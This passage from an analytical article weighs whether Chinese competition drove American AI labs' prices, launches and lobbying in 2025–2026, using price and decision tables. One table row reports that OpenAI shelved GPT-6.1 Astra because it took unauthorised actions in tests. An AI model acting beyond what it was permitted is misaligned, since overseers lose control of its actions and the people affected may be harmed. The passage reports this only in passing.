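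| GPT Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT Sol | $2 / $10 | $2 / $10 |
| Qwen4-Max | new model | $1.50 / $4.50 |

Anthropic cut Fable's price by 20% on 9 November, and OpenAI did the same with Astra eight days later. Output from either model still costs almost nine times as much as output from Alibaba's flagship. A company trying to match Chinese prices would have had to cut much further, so the reductions look more like competition between the two American companies.

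Chinese competition is more likely to have influenced the price of Sol. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's output cost twice as much as Kimi K3's. By the end of September, OpenAI was charging $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, a third less than K3's July price. However, Sol had been OpenAI's leading model in July and had since become the cheaper alternative to Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the new models as an advance in cost efficiency. Competition from K3 may have led OpenAI to pass more of the savings on to customers, but falling costs and American rivals could explain the price on their own.

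Companies mention China much more readily when they want something from the government. Anthropic was asking for tighter chip controls within weeks of R1's release. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Max von Thun, the director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told the magazine that many people at these companies sincerely believe what they say about safety, but that the companies also have a commercial interest in the rules because they are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A developer also gives up far less by asking for chip controls than by delaying one of its own models.

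### What the decisions have in common

| Date | Decision | Reason the company gave | Did China move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI launches o3-mini | planned since December | no, it was on schedule |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | Altman's doubts about staying closed | probably the decision to publish, not the date |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | the model's hacking ability | no sign of it |
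| July–September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI launch Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra after Kimi K3 | none that mentions K3 | timing alone can't show it |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI slows Astra and restricts its hacking functions | the Critical rating and the Hugging Face attack | no, OpenAI slowed down despite K3 |
| September 2026 | Meta delays Muse | safety and security | no sign of it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | unauthorised actions in tests | no |
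| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | near-Astra ability at a lower price | possibly the price |
| November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | better work at lower cost | American rivalry explains it better |

Altman's remarks in early 2025 are the only explanations quoted here in which a company links its own releases to a Chinese competitor. The open-weight model that followed, gpt-oss, was weaker than OpenAI's best. China's influence is clearest in lobbying and in the decision to publish gpt-oss, and less certain in the prices of cheaper models. It is hard to find in decisions about the most capable models, which makes commercial sense because customers who need the best model mostly have to choose between American ones.

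The public record probably makes the companies look more restrained than they are. A company has to explain a delay if people were expecting the model, and may get credit for being careful, but no company announces that it cut two weeks from its safety tests because of a rival. If Chinese competition had shortened the testing of every American model in 2026 by a week, the decisions in the table might look no different.

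China could also influence decisions made long before a launch, such as how much computing power to buy or how fast to train. A company could follow Amodei's rule for years, slowing down no more than its lead over China allows, and still hold back individual models whenever its tests went badly.

The most useful new evidence would be when each company finished a model, when it planned at that point to release it, and how much testing it had scheduled. Outsiders could then check whether companies release finished models sooner after a strong Chinese launch, and whether an American launch has the same effect.
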